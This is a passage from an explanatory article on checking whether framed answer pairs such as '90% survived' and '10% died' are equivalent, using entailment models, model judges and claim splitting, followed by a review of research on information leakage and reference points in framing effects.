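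Evidence from mathematics suggests such errors are common. Poiroux and colleagues had people check GPT-4o's translations of undergraduate exercises into Lean. The model got 31.0% right with one attempt each and 45.1% when a program selected the best of 50 attempts. Current models are probably much better, and a sentence about survival is far simpler than most of these exercises. But the published reference translations also had mistakes in 118 of 371 entries (31.8%), so references need checking too.

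Rewording a statement can also change how well a model translates it. In *Evaluating Autoformalization Robustness via Semantically Similar Paraphrasing*, Moore and Shah (2025) had two models paraphrase mathematical statements and then translate the originals and the paraphrases into formal languages. The table shows how often the first Lean translation compiled, meaning Lean could read it without errors.

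| Translating model | Original wording | Paraphrase by GPT-4o-mini | Paraphrase by Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 9.7% | 7.3% | 7.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 37.5% | 45.3% | 47.2% |

The paraphrases helped one model and hurt the other. They may have helped Claude because the models wrote them from the formal statements, which could have made the prose closer to Lean. A translation that compiles can still be wrong, and Moore and Shah did not test whether the original and the paraphrase produced equivalent formulas. They also relied on automatic similarity scores, which do not prove that the paraphrases kept the meaning. The study shows that translation is sensitive to wording, but not how often it would lead to a wrong verdict on an answer pair.

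Writing the formulas by hand is safer for short answers. If a set is too large for that, the builder can define the variables from the fact record and have a model translate each answer separately, so that it cannot adjust one translation to fit the other. A person should compare each formula with its sentence before running the solver, checking especially for words missing from the formula, such as "about", "at least" and "of the disease".

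## Checking equivalence with entailment models and model judges

A prover needs formulas, but an entailment model, also called a natural language inference (NLI) model, works on the answers as written. It takes two texts, a premise and a hypothesis, and outputs three probabilities that add up to 1. These estimate whether the hypothesis follows from the premise (entailment), conflicts with it (contradiction) or does neither (neutral). A builder can also use a general language model as a model judge by asking it whether two answers mean the same thing. Both methods are fast enough for thousands of pairs, but most existing filters were built for paraphrases and can make errors on pairs that differ in framing.

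### Scoring both directions

Entailment has a direction, so the builder runs the model on answers A and B, swaps them and runs it again. The pair passes if the lower of the two entailment probabilities exceeds a threshold t:

min(P(B follows from A), P(A follows from B)) > t

Suppose answer A is "Of the 200 adults who began the treatment, 90% survived at least five years", and answer B adds "and most of them returned to work". A model might give 0.98 for A following from B and 0.06 for B following from A. The lower score reflects B's extra claim, but a check that averaged the two scores would miss it if the threshold were 0.5, because the average is 0.52.

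An entailment model's score shows how strongly the model favours the label "entailment", which it learned from examples, so a score of 0.9 does not mean that 90% of pairs with that score are sound. The labels in many datasets record what people think follows, which can include implicatures. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) calls the result "entailment by democracy". A model trained on such labels might label "She took the drug before she recovered" as following from "She took the drug and recovered".

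Some researchers instead use a sentence encoder, which turns each text into a list of numbers, and measure how similar the lists are. This is a poor test of equivalence. In *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence*, Hoche, Guimard and Franchi (2026) had a language model change the key fact in 1,000 correct answers, for example by crediting *The Origin of Species* to Alfred Wallace instead of Charles Darwin. The encoder gave the original and altered answers an average similarity of 0.91.

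### Splitting long answers into claims

A single score for a long answer does not show which sentence is at fault. The builder can find out by splitting the answer into claims:

1. Split answer A into claims that each make sense alone.
2. Use the whole of answer B as the premise and each claim from A as a hypothesis.
3. Record the lowest entailment score.
4. Swap the answers and repeat.

The pair passes if both recorded scores exceed the threshold. *CLATTER* (2025) applies the same strict rule when checking a claim against a document, rejecting the whole claim if any component is neutral or contradicted. Splitting and checking can use different models. *MaxIM* (2026), for example, splits passages with Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and checks the claims in batches with GPT-4.1.

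The check will miss faults if the list of claims is wrong. *CREDENCE* (2026) sets four requirements: each claim makes at most one checkable assertion, the claims together cover the original sentence, every named entity appears in at least one claim, and no two claims are near-duplicates. Coverage matters most for answer pairs. If the splitter shortens "10% died within five years" to "10% died", the checker won't compare the time windows.

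Even published examples of splitting text into claims contain errors. *CLATTER* splits a sentence about a motorcycle parked by "paint chipped doors" into claims that include "the doors are paint". In *DecMetrics* (2025), claims are meant to be self-contained, but the worked example includes "The range includes quirky and offbeat roles", which does not name the actor. A builder can catch such errors by checking whether the combined claims and the original answer entail each other.

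Both answers should go through the same splitter with the same prompt. *CREDENCE* reports that using different prompts for different models had created an unfair gap of up to 0.14 in a score measuring how well the models' claims matched the expected ones.

Splitting answers into claims also makes the test stricter. Two answers with five claims each need ten checks. If the checker passes each sound claim 97% of the time and its errors are independent, it will pass only 0.97¹⁰, or about 74%, of sound pairs. A threshold that works for single sentences may therefore be too high for long answers.

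### Three filters from 2026

Three studies from 2026 used filters of this kind to test whether language models answer reworded questions consistently. In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) used GPT-4.1-mini to paraphrase benchmark questions and judge whether each paraphrase matched the original. Each paraphrase also had to score above 0.75 in both directions on the entailment model bart-large-mnli. In *Revealing What Benchmark Scores Hide* (2026), the same team used GPT-5 and GPT-5.4-mini as judges, so the model that wrote the paraphrases no longer judged them.

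In *Same Patient, Different Words, Different Diagnosis?*, Alkaeed, Qayyum and colleagues (2026) used three entailment models to filter 2,000 rewordings of 200 medical questions. To pass, a rewording needed a score of 0.85 or more in both directions from at least two of the three. Two language models, GPT-5.2 and MedLLaMA3, then judged the 1,776 rewordings that passed, and a clinician reviewed the same rewordings without seeing the language models' verdicts.

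| Study | Model judges | Entailment filter | Human check | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Same Question, Different Answers* | One | One model, above 0.75 | About 1,250 pairs, five annotators | 92.4–98.0% agreement, depending on the benchmark |
| *Revealing What Benchmark Scores Hide* | Two | One model, above 0.75 | 1,072 pairs, five annotators | 96.9–98.0% agreement |
| Alkaeed and colleagues | Two | Two of three models, at least 0.85 | 1,776 pairs, one clinician | 1,761 pairs accepted (99.2%) |

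The first two rows are probably not independent. Both studies report 460, 232 and 380 pairs from the same three benchmarks, and two of the three agreement figures are the same in both.

The results give much more evidence about accepted pairs than about rejected ones. Both papers by Faghih and colleagues describe a human check of the paraphrases that the filter kept. Alkaeed and colleagues' clinician did not review the 224 rewordings that the entailment models rejected. If all 224 were sound, the filter wrongly rejected about 11% of the sound rewordings. The clinician did review the 23 that the model judges rejected, and reinstated 8.

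Adding a second judge can greatly reduce the number of paraphrases kept. In *Same Question, Different Answers*, requiring a second judge to agree raised human agreement on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, from 92.4% to about 97.7%. But the average number of paraphrases per question fell from 8.44 to 7.30 with GPT-5 as the second judge and to 4.37 with GPT-5.4-mini. GPT-5.4-mini removed almost half of the paraphrases, and most of those were probably sound, because people had disagreed with the original filter on fewer than 8% of the pairs they checked.

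Agreement between models is also weaker evidence than it looks, because models can make the same errors. Suppose three models each accept 10% of faulty pairs. At least two of them will accept the same faulty pair 2.8% of the time if their errors are independent, but 10% of the time if their errors are identical. The errors of Alkaeed and colleagues' three models probably overlap, since the models' names indicate that all three were trained on MNLI, a large entailment dataset.

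*Can You Learn Semantics Through Next-Word Prediction?* (2024) lists pairs that two entailment models both wrongly accepted. In one, a speaker tells an audience that "we too" are standing on a "burning platform" and later promises to share what he has learned. Both models accepted "I have learned that we are standing on a burning platform", which combines two statements that the speaker made separately.

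None of these validation figures applies to framing pairs. Alkaeed and colleagues told the model that wrote the rewordings not to change any number or negation, so it should never have turned "90% survived" into "10% died".

### Answers of different lengths

Hoche and colleagues tested an entailment model on 1,000 pairs of correct answers. Each pair consisted of the shortest and longest of 20 answers that a language model had given to the same question. A typical pair was "Charles Darwin" and "The Origin of Species was written by Charles Darwin, who published it in 1859". The average entailment probability across both directions was 0.291. The lower of a pair's two scores decides whether it passes, and these lower scores must average 0.291 or less.

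Hoche and colleagues count rejecting the Darwin pair as a failure because they want to know whether two answers name the same author. For a framing test, the rejection is correct because the long answer adds a publication date, which a rater could reward.

More seriously, Hoche and colleagues found an average score of only 0.265 on 1,000 pairs such as "The capital of France is Paris" and "Paris", even though both answers give the same fact in reply to the same question. They attribute the low score to the model's training on human-annotated text, which biased it toward complete sentences. A builder can avoid the problem by writing both answers as full sentences.

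Hoche and colleagues trained an encoder that takes the question and an answer together as input. It gave the short and long answers an average similarity of 0.801. That suits their purpose, but answer pairs need a stricter check that detects an added date. The average for the sentence and bare name (0.574) was also fairly close to the average for the pairs with a changed fact (0.45), so a single threshold would probably misclassify many of these pairs.

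### Numbers, negation and complements

Early entailment models were poor at numbers. *EQUATE* (2019) tested OpenAI's original GPT model on pairs of news sentences, and its accuracy fell from 72.04% to 51.18% when the researchers changed a number in the hypothesis. They concluded that the model relied more on words than on quantities. *Text Modular Networks* (2020) describes a question-answering system with a special rule that subtracts the stated number from 100 when a question asks what percentage did not do something.

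Recent language models do much better on some kinds of negation. *Generics and Default Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models scoring above 90% overall mostly handled negation well, but GPT-4o models fell to chance or below on three patterns of inference when the prompt gave no examples. Weaker models varied widely.

In *SciTrek* (2025), none of 13 models answered more than 19% of the 132 negated questions correctly. But these questions also required models to work out quantities from long collections of scientific articles. When the researchers read the reasoning of three models, they found that the plans were usually right and the counts were often wrong. The low scores are therefore weak evidence about how well a judge would compare two sentences.

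None of these results covers complements such as "90% survived" and "10% died". An entailment model that relies on surface cues could easily mark that pair as a contradiction, because both the numbers and the verbs differ. *Polarity Composition Hypothesis* (2026) cites test suites for negation, such as ScoNe and NaN-NLI, but a builder still needs to test the checker on complements.

One way to make the task easier is to add to the premise the assumption that the solver also needed: "Every adult either survived at least five years or died within five years."

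The other option is to let the numeric test check the complement. Once the answers pass that test, the builder replaces the framed part of both with the same neutral wording, such as "180 were alive and 20 were dead after five years". The entailment model then compares the neutral versions. If one answer also says that most survivors returned to work, the comparison will reveal the addition. The neutral versions are only for checking, and the raters still see the framed ones.

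### Paraphrase filters and frames

Most equivalence filters come from research on paraphrases, which treats a change of tone as a fault, whereas framing pairs are meant to change the tone. In both their papers, Faghih and colleagues tell the judge to accept a rewording only if it keeps the meaning without "changing sentiment". A judge that follows this instruction should reject "10% died" as a rewording of "90% survived". *Same Question, Different Answers* also has the judge consider whether the two texts "imply the same thing", which rules out many logically equivalent frames.

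Such a filter could bias the results of a framing test as well as shrink the set of pairs. It would tend to remove the pairs with the strongest contrast in tone, which are the most likely to show a large framing effect, so a tester might find only a small one.

These pipelines also discard rewordings that are too similar to the original. Faghih and colleagues remove a paraphrase if the words it shares with the original make up more than 80% of the shorter text. Here are the two answers written from the fact record for the invented trial:

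- "Of the 200 adults who began the treatment, 90% survived at least five years, according to the trial report."
- "Of the 200 adults who began the treatment, 10% died within five years, according to the trial report."

The two answers share 15 of the 18 words in the shorter one, or 83%, so the filter would discard the pair before any model compared their meanings. High overlap is desirable in a framing pair because it leaves fewer other differences that could affect the ratings.

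A filter designed for framing can have the opposite problem. In *Stability Regimes for Framing-Sensitive Fine-Tuning in Language Models* (2026), a model restated 191,817 claims in each of five styles, such as emotional or authoritative. A model judge then checked whether each restatement answered the same true-or-false question as the original. Between 80.8% and 97.2% of restatements passed, depending on the style.

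The judge's instructions allowed "additional information" that supported the frame, so a restatement could pass without being equivalent to the original claim. The lengths suggest that the restatements often did add information. The original claims averaged 21.4 tokens (words or pieces of words), while the sensationalist versions averaged 36.9.

### A judge prompt about facts alone

A better prompt would tell the judge to ignore tone but reject added facts. *CorpusQA* (2026) comes close, though its prompt does not mention tone. The judge must decide whether two answers have "identical values or meaning, even when written in different forms or notations", and give an explanation before the verdict. Alkaeed and colleagues' prompt is also useful because it lists the details that must not change, including dosages, laboratory values, severity and negation.

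The following prompt combines these features with a check in both directions:

> You will receive a question, a list of background assumptions and two answers. Decide whether the two answers state the same facts. Ignore tone and whether the wording sounds favourable or unfavourable.
>
> 1. List every fact in each answer. Include the population, outcome, number, time window and source, and keep words such as "about" and "at least".
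> 2. For each fact in Answer 1, decide whether it must be true if Answer 2 and the assumptions are true. Quote the words you relied on and show any arithmetic.
> 3. Do the same for each fact in Answer 2.
> 4. If any fact fails this test, describe a situation in which one answer is true and the other is false.
> 5. Finish with one verdict: SAME FACTS, EXTRA FACT IN ANSWER 1, EXTRA FACT IN ANSWER 2 or DIFFERENT FACTS.

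Like the axioms for a solver, the background assumptions should state how the outcomes divide the population, but not the results themselves.

Step 4 gives a person something concrete to check. If the judge outputs the objection that eight patients might have been lost to follow-up, the builder can check it against the fact record and then either reject it or repair the pair. The four verdicts also show which answer to edit.

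The builder should run the prompt twice with the answers in opposite orders and send the pair to a person if the verdicts conflict. The frame may also bias the judge. *More or Less Wrong* found that the words "more" and "less" biased models' answers even in simple arithmetic. Because the prompt tells the judge to ignore tone, the judge may accept "only 10% died", so the builder needs a separate check of what each wording implies.

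### Calibrating a checker

Neither a threshold nor a prompt is reliable until the builder has tried it on pairs whose status is known. The procedure is as follows:

1. Collect sound pairs like those in the planned set, with the same topics, lengths and kinds of frame.
2. Make faulty pairs by introducing one error at a time, such as a changed denominator, a missing time window, "safe" swapped for "not dangerous", or an added claim.
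3. Have at least two people label every pair from the fact record without seeing the checker's scores.
4. Choose the threshold or prompt on half of the pairs.
5. Measure the error rates on the other half, separately for each kind of fault.

The answers in each faulty pair should be almost equivalent, because a checker that rejects unrelated answers may still not notice when one answer omits a time window.

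The set of sound pairs should also include some plain rewordings that keep the same frame. If the checker accepts 95% of these rewordings but only 60% of the sound pairs that change the frame, the change of frame is probably affecting its verdicts.

Borrowing a threshold from another study is risky. *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (2026) used word overlap as a low-compute substitute for a model judge. The threshold that best matched the judge was 0.50 for answers from Llama and Mistral models and 0.80 for answers from Qwen models. Changing the judge can matter too. *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests* (2025) found that the accuracy of a small Qwen judge differed from that of a much larger one by only 1.4% on average, but that the small judge rejected non-obvious rewordings more often. Many framing pairs are also non-obvious rewordings.

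*Guarding the Meaning* (2025) shows why accuracy alone is a poor measure. At a threshold of 0.80, its equivalence judge correctly classified 81.65% of labelled sentence pairs, but only 64.12% of the pairs it accepted were equivalent, and it accepted only 57.10% of the equivalent pairs. These figures imply that about a quarter of the pairs were equivalent, so a judge that rejected every pair would have been about 75% accurate.

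Raising the threshold made that judge's acceptances more reliable but also made it reject more equivalent pairs. *Guarding the Meaning* treats such losses as fairly harmless because they only make the training set smaller. They do more damage in a framing test if the lost pairs are those with the strongest frames.

### Working out precision

The proportion of accepted pairs that are sound, or precision, depends on the batch as well as the checker. Three rates determine it:

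- The fault rate f is the share of all candidate pairs that are faulty.
- The sensitivity s is the share of faulty pairs that the checker flags.
- The false-alarm rate a is the share of sound pairs that the checker flags.

Precision = (1 − f)(1 − a) / [(1 − f)(1 − a) + f(1 − s)]

Suppose a builder runs a checker with 90% sensitivity and a 20% false-alarm rate on 1,000 pairs, of which 10% are faulty. The checker flags 90 of the 100 faulty pairs and accepts the other 10. It also flags 180 of the 900 sound pairs and accepts the other 720. Precision, the share of accepted pairs that are sound, is therefore 720/730, or 98.6%. The next table shows the results for the same checker at other fault rates.

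| Fault rate | Sound pairs accepted | Faulty pairs accepted | Precision | Pairs flagged | Share of flagged pairs that are faulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 784 | 2 | 99.7% | 214 | 8.4% |
| 10% | 720 | 10 | 98.6% | 270 | 33.3% |
| 40% | 480 | 40 | 92.3% | 480 | 75.0% |

Accepting every pair in that batch would already give a precision of 90%, so the checker's 98.6% is a smaller improvement than it sounds. Two-thirds of the flagged pairs are sound, so a person should review them before discarding any. If a language model writes the next batch and 40% of the pairs are faulty, about one in 13 accepted pairs will be faulty, even with the same checker.

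The builder can estimate the fault rate by having people label a random sample of the unfiltered candidates. A calibration set with equal numbers of sound and faulty pairs gives the sensitivity and false-alarm rate, but it can't be used to estimate the real batch's fault rate because its own is set by design.

A small calibration set leaves a checker's miss rate uncertain. If a checker flags all 60 faulty pairs in a test, it could still miss up to about 5% of similar faults, at 95% confidence. Lowering that limit to 1% takes about 300 faulty pairs with no misses. A builder with fewer than a few hundred answer pairs may find it easier to have people check all of them and use the models to flag possible faults.

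## What equivalent wording still tells the reader

An answer pair can pass the numeric test, the solver and a model judge and still tell its readers different things. Those checks compare what the two answers state. Readers can also learn from the writer's choice between the two wordings, because people rarely pick their words at random. Sher and McKenzie call this information leakage. Their account has four steps:

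1. A doctor who could say either "90% survive" or "10% die" has some reason for choosing one. The doctor may have an older treatment in mind, or may want to warn the patient.
2. These reasons depend on the situation, so doctors use each wording more often in some situations than in others.
3. Patients have picked up this pattern from ordinary conversation, even if they could not describe it.
4. A patient who hears "10% die" therefore has evidence of a situation in which doctors tend to say that, such as a death rate above the usual one.

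Leong and colleagues expect people to make this inference mostly without conscious reasoning. If everyone could easily see that the two wordings carried different information, framing effects would hardly have seemed a problem for theories of rational choice.

### How much a wording reveals

Bayes' rule gives the strength of the evidence. Suppose a new treatment has a death rate of 10%, and a patient does not know whether that is worse (W) or better (B) than usual. After the doctor says "10% die", the chance that it is worse is:

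P(W | "10% die") = P("10% die" | W) × P(W) / [P("10% die" | W) × P(W) + P("10% die" | B) × P(B)]

Suppose doctors say "10% die" 50% of the time when the treatment is worse than usual and 20% of the time when it is better, and otherwise say "90% survive". If a patient starts out thinking worse and better equally likely, the probability that the treatment is worse after hearing "10% die" is 0.25/(0.25 + 0.10), or 71%. After hearing "90% survive", it is 0.25/(0.25 + 0.40), or 38%.

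| Doctor says | Rate if worse than usual | Rate if better than usual | Ratio of the rates | Patient's chance of "worse" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "10% die" | 50% | 20% | 2.5 | 71% |
| "90% survive" | 50% | 80% | 0.625 | 38% |

The patient should multiply the odds of "worse" by the ratio. Hearing "10% die" multiplies them by 2.5, while hearing "90% survive" divides them by only 1.6. The death wording is stronger evidence because doctors in this example use it less often.

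Real speakers may well have a default of this kind. *The Framing Preference for Large and Increasing Components* (2021) studies how people's descriptions of a whole with two parts depend on which part has increased and which is larger. If people usually name the larger part, a doctor would say "90% survive" without any special reason, so the wording reveals little. A doctor who says "10% die" has passed over the larger part, so a listener has more cause to wonder why.

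These beliefs can produce a framing effect in a perfectly rational rater. The patient might rate the treatment 8 out of 10 if it were certainly better than usual and 4 if it were certainly worse. Weighting those ratings by the chances in the table gives 6.5 after "90% survive" and 5.1 after "10% die", a gap of about 1.3 points.

The gap shrinks if the patient already knows something about the usual death rate. A patient who starts 95% sure that the treatment is better than usual should move to 88% after the death wording and 97% after the survival wording. The ratings then differ by only 0.3 points. If doctors used each wording equally often in both situations, the ratio would be 1 and the patient would learn nothing from the choice of wording about how the treatment compares with the usual one.

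### Reference points in cups, treatments and dice

A reference point is the earlier, usual or expected level with which someone compares a value. According to the reference point hypothesis, speakers tend to name the part of a whole that is above its reference point, and listeners infer that the named part is above its reference point.

McKenzie and Nelson (2003) tested both halves of this hypothesis in *What a speaker's choice of frame reveals*. Some participants acted as speakers and described a 4-ounce cup with water up to the 2-ounce line. They tended to call it "half full" if it had started out empty; 88% did so, according to the blog Joyful Public Speaking (2018). In a medical version, speakers were more likely to state a treatment's mortality when it was above the reference level than when it was below.

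Other participants, acting as listeners, read that someone had described a glass as "half full" or "half empty" after the amount of water changed, and said whether it had been full or empty before. McKenzie and colleagues report that people were more likely to infer that the glass had been full when they read "half empty". They were also more likely to infer this from "1/4 empty" than from "3/4 full", and from "3/4 empty" than from "1/4 full". For treatments, people were more likely to infer that an old treatment had a lower survival rate when they read that the new one had 50% survival rather than 50% mortality.

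The listeners also drew a stronger conclusion from the less common wording. People usually describe containers by how full they are, so "half empty" gives a listener more information. As a group, the listeners were more confident that a "half empty" glass had been full than that a "half full" glass had been empty, as Bayes' rule implies they should be.

Participants in a pencil-and-paper study might guess what the researchers expect, so in 2006 Sher and McKenzie ran an experiment with two real cups, one full of water and the other empty. A researcher asked each participant, supposedly just to get things started, to pour water from one cup into the other and then place either "a half-full cup" or "a half-empty cup" on a marked square. Both cups held the same amount after pouring, so either cup fit the request. Participants asked for a half-empty cup were more likely to choose the one that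 had started full. Questionnaires afterwards showed that participants had not realised the experiment was about how they understood the phrase.

Another of their experiments tested speakers, who each rolled a die six times and then described the outcome. Some dice had five white sides and one black side, so a person would expect about one black result, and others had the colours reversed. The researchers had secretly weighted some of the dice, which produced outcomes the participants did not expect. When black and white each came up three times, 83% of participants whose die had one black side said that it "came up black three out of six times", compared with 36% of those whose die had five black sides.

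We can use these two figures to calculate what a listener should infer. Suppose a listener who has not seen the die thinks the two kinds are equally likely, and hears that it came up black three times out of six. The chance that black is the rarer colour is then 0.83/(0.83 + 0.36), or 70%. If the description had named white instead, the chance would be 0.17/(0.17 + 0.64), or 21%. Neither colour is a good or bad outcome here, so the speakers' preference for one word cannot come from wanting to make the result sound favourable.

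### The speaker's attitude

A wording can also reveal what the speaker thinks of the thing described. Sher and McKenzie call this an implicit recommendation. The recommendation matters even when the listener already knows the usual level. A patient may know that a 10% death rate is normal for an operation and still take "10% die" as a sign that the surgeon advises against it.

To test this, Sher and McKenzie gave participants one of two descriptions of a research and development team. One team consisted of leaders in their fields, whose successes were revolutionary and whose failures were valiant. The other was utterly incompetent. The two teams had the same success rate, but the strong team took on harder projects, so there was no obvious reason to think its rate was higher than expected. Participants then described the team to a supervisor by completing three sentences, one of which required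 either the number of successes or the number of failures. They were much more likely to give the number of successes for the strong team than for the incompetent one.

This experiment looked at how speakers describe a team, while a 1989 study by Duchon and colleagues had participants play the supervisor. According to McKenzie and colleagues, those participants gave a team a larger budget when they read that 30 of its 50 projects had succeeded than when they read that 20 had not succeeded. If people tend to describe good teams by their successes, a supervisor has some reason to think better of a team described that way.

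Sher and McKenzie suggest that reference points and attitudes both work through salience, meaning how prominent something is in the speaker's mind. If a football team's victories are dramatic and its defeats dull, for example, people would probably talk about its wins, whatever its usual win rate. They concede that this idea is vague, because nobody has a general theory of what makes an attribute salient. The reference point hypothesis is narrower and easier to test.

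To show that a wording leaks a reference point, a researcher varies the usual level and keeps the speaker's opinion neutral. To show that it leaks an attitude, the researcher varies the quality of the thing described and keeps the reference point the same, as in the study of research teams. In ordinary use, the two leaks often occur together. For example, a doctor who thinks a death rate is unusually high will probably also think poorly of the treatment.

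### "Girls are just as good as boys at math"

Word order alone can signal the reference point of a comparison. For example, "girls are just as good as boys at math" makes boys the standard and so hints that boys are better. In *How syntax promotes stereotypes*, Holmes, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested who draws this inference and who accepts it, in two experiments with 1,593 participants in total.

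In the first experiment, 597 American adults read a short report about a study that had found equal maths scores for girls and boys. Half of them read three comparisons stating that girls did as well as boys, and the other half read that boys did as well as girls. Participants then chose which gender they thought was naturally more skilled at maths. Afterwards they saw the report again and copied out the part that had influenced them most. The researchers called anyone who copied or paraphrased one of the comparisons a "citer".

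The second experiment used the same method with groups that have no well-known maths stereotype. One version compared children from Alberta and Manitoba, and the other compared children from Montana and Wyoming. The table shows how often participants chose the first group listed in each row.

| Groups | Participants | Chose first group when it was the standard | Chose first group when it was not |
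|---|---|---|---|
| Boys, girls | Non-citers (29%) | 77% | 35% |
| Boys, girls | Citers (71%) | 51% | 29% |
| Alberta, Manitoba | All | 58% | 45% |
| Montana, Wyoming | All | 65% | 43% |

In the first experiment, both citers and non-citers were more likely to choose boys when boys were the standard, by 22 percentage points for citers and 42 for non-citers. The difference between the two groups came almost entirely from the version that fitted the stereotype, in which girls were as good as boys. With Montana and Wyoming, where there was no stereotype to resist, the effect was similar in both groups.

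Holmes and colleagues conclude that many citers noticed the implication and rejected it. Another part of the study supports the claim that they noticed it. In eight questions about two fictional peoples, the Balurians and the Arigans, participants either predicted which comparison a journalist with a stated prejudice would write or inferred what a journalist believed from the comparison in an article. Citers did about as well as non-citers in the first experiment and better in the second, so missing the hint probably doesn't explain their smaller framing effect with boys and girls.

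Across the whole sample, people who answered more of these questions correctly were more likely to choose the group that was the standard in the maths report. In the first experiment, participants who chose that group scored 80% on average, while those who chose the other scored 70%. The difference was modest, but it remained after the researchers controlled for reflective thinking, skill at reading other people's minds and the wish to give socially acceptable answers.

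The evidence that people who cited the comparison rejected the implication is less direct. Participants chose what to cite after making their judgement, so some may have cited the comparison to justify that judgement. Those who cited it may also have differed from the others in their views about gender. Holmes and colleagues acknowledge that their case rests partly on comparing experiments and on such after-the-fact explanations.

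The question also forced participants to pick one group, although the report said the two were equal. A reader who believed the report could only pick one and express low confidence in the choice. The report's literal message still seems to have weakened the belief that Albertans were better, and the word order affected how much. Among people who read no report, 73% chose Alberta, compared with 58% of those who read one version and 45% of those who read the other.

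A tester who discards raters for saying the wording affected them may be removing the less affected ones. In these results, the comparison changed answers less among people who cited it as influential than among those who did not.

### Associations and order of retrieval

Leong and colleagues describe two explanations other than leakage for why people rate a treatment higher when they read about survival. One is the associative account proposed by Levin and colleagues, in which a positive word evokes positive associations that make the judgement more favourable. In this account, beef described as "75% lean" seems better because "lean" brings pleasant things to mind.

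Query theory, which Hardisty, Johnson and Weber applied to framing in 2010, attributes the effect to the order in which people retrieve evidence from memory. A person who reads "lean" first looks for reasons to like the beef and then for reasons to dislike it. The first search produces more reasons than the second, so the evidence they retrieve is more favourable overall.

Both accounts usually treat framing effects as irrational, because neither a word's associations nor the order of someone's thoughts changes the value of the beef. They also make different predictions from the leakage account. If associations alone caused the framing effect, telling people how lean beef usually is should make little difference to it, whereas that information should reduce the effect if people are inferring the usual level. Leong and colleagues' experiments, with basketball players as the main example, support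 a role for inference.

The maths study is hard to explain through associations with particular words, since both versions of the report used the same words. A simple version of query theory also fits it badly, because it predicts that people will think first of the group named first and so favour it, but participants favoured the group named second. However, the study tested only comparisons between groups, so its results do not rule out either account for "survive" and "die", where the words themselves differ.

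The explanations are compatible. A patient who reads "10% die" might infer that the usual death rate is lower, feel a little worse because of the word "die", and think of the risks first. Evidence for one process does not rule out the others, and a tester cannot determine from a single gap in average ratings how much each contributed.

### Meaning or implicature

If readers learn from "10% die" that deaths are unusually common, is that part of what the sentence means or something they work out from its use? Fisher (2020) takes up this question in *Meaning and framing*, using attribute frames to test where semantics (the study of what sentences mean) ends and pragmatics (the study of what people convey by using them) begins.

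The suggestion can reasonably be called an implicature. A doctor can say "10% of patients die, which is fewer than usual" without contradiction, just as someone can say that two events happened but not in the order told. The suggestion also seems to depend on who is speaking. People would infer less from a computer printout that always reports deaths than from a doctor who could have reported either deaths or survivals.

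On the other hand, the suggestion seems to come from the words themselves. "Half empty" suggests that the glass was fuller before, even when the listener knows nothing about the speaker. The saved and lost wordings of the disease problem also fail Geurts's substitution test, a sign that they differ in meaning.

A third possibility is that the hint is part of the words' conventional meaning but does not affect whether the sentence is true, like the contrast that "but" suggests in "small but clean".

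The hint matters to logical equivalence only if it affects whether an answer is true. If it did, "10% die" would be false whenever the usual death rate was above 10%, and it would not be logically equivalent to "90% survive". Hardly anyone would call it false in that case. The pair is therefore logically equivalent but not information equivalent, whatever the hint is called. McKenzie and colleagues similarly doubt that a difference in meaning matters for rationality unless it also gives the listener different information.

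### Is it an error to respond to the frame?

Tversky and Kahneman regarded framing effects as errors because they violate description invariance, and believed that people who made these errors would agree. In 1984 they wrote that people who saw their own conflicting answers were typically puzzled and wanted to be consistent, even though each answer still appealed to them. Kahneman repeated in 2002 that people who show framing effects "wish their minds were able to avoid them". McKenzie and colleagues point out that Kahneman and Tversky offered anecdotes but no data for this claim.

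McKenzie and colleagues argue that description invariance is a sound rule only if we assume that the frames leak no relevant information and that a rational person's preferences are complete. Preferences are complete if, for any two options, the person either prefers one or values them exactly equally.

Complete preferences are a stronger requirement than they sound. If someone values two options exactly equally, the smallest improvement to one should settle the choice. But a person may value a hat at somewhere between $10 and $20 without having an exact price in mind, and lowering the price by a cent would not help them decide. When neither option is better by the person's own values, they can choose one after reading the first wording and the other after reading the second without making a bad choice.

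A similar argument applies to ratings. A rater may think a treatment deserves between 6 and 8 out of 10 and have no reason to prefer one score within that range. Giving 7.5 to one wording and 6.5 to the other is then inconsistent but hardly wrong. This argument cannot explain why the survival wording regularly gets the higher score, but leakage and the rival accounts can.

McKenzie and colleagues also distinguish errors, which violate a rule in an experiment, from mistakes, which have bad consequences in real life. They compare framing effects to visual illusions. People misjudge the size of two tables in a drawing because their visual system treats the drawing as a scene with depth, which works well for real objects. A man who lost his sight at age three and regained it 40 years later did not see the illusion, but he also had trouble interpreting images in three dimensions. By analogy, a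 listener who was never affected by frames might be missing something useful.

This defence has limits. In another study by Kahneman and Tversky, people made one choice about gains and one about losses. Many people's two choices combined into a gamble slightly worse than the one the opposite choices would have given them. Two answers can each be reasonable and still make a bad combination, and McKenzie and colleagues accept that such combinations are errors.

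### What participants think

McKenzie and colleagues report three of their own experiments, then not yet published in full, on whether people regard framing effects as errors. In one, participants read about a doctor who could tell a patient either that 80% of patients are cured or that 20% remain sick. A pie chart showed that the facts were the same. Just over half of the participants thought being influenced by the doctor's wording would be in the patient's interest. Reading an argument for either side, or for both, made no significant difference.

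In another experiment, participants rated how lean some ground beef was compared with other beef on the market, once after reading "85% lean" and once after reading "15% fat". Their two ratings differed in 45% of cases. When they saw the descriptions side by side, with a note that only the wording differed, 15% of participants changed a rating. They then judged how reasonable it was to rate the beef differently, on an 11-point scale with a midpoint of 6, both before and after reading arguments for each side:

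| Participants | Before the arguments | After the arguments |
|---|---|---|
| Rated the beef differently | 6.4 | 6.6 |
| Rated the beef the same | 3.3 | 4.4 |
| All | 4.7 | 5.4 |

The third experiment used a version of the disease problem and a scale from −3 (unreasonable) to 3 (reasonable). The average rating was 0.4, higher among people whose choices had changed with the wording (1.3) than among the rest (0.1). Arguments again had almost no effect. These figures come from the 53% of participants who correctly answered a difficult question about the arguments.

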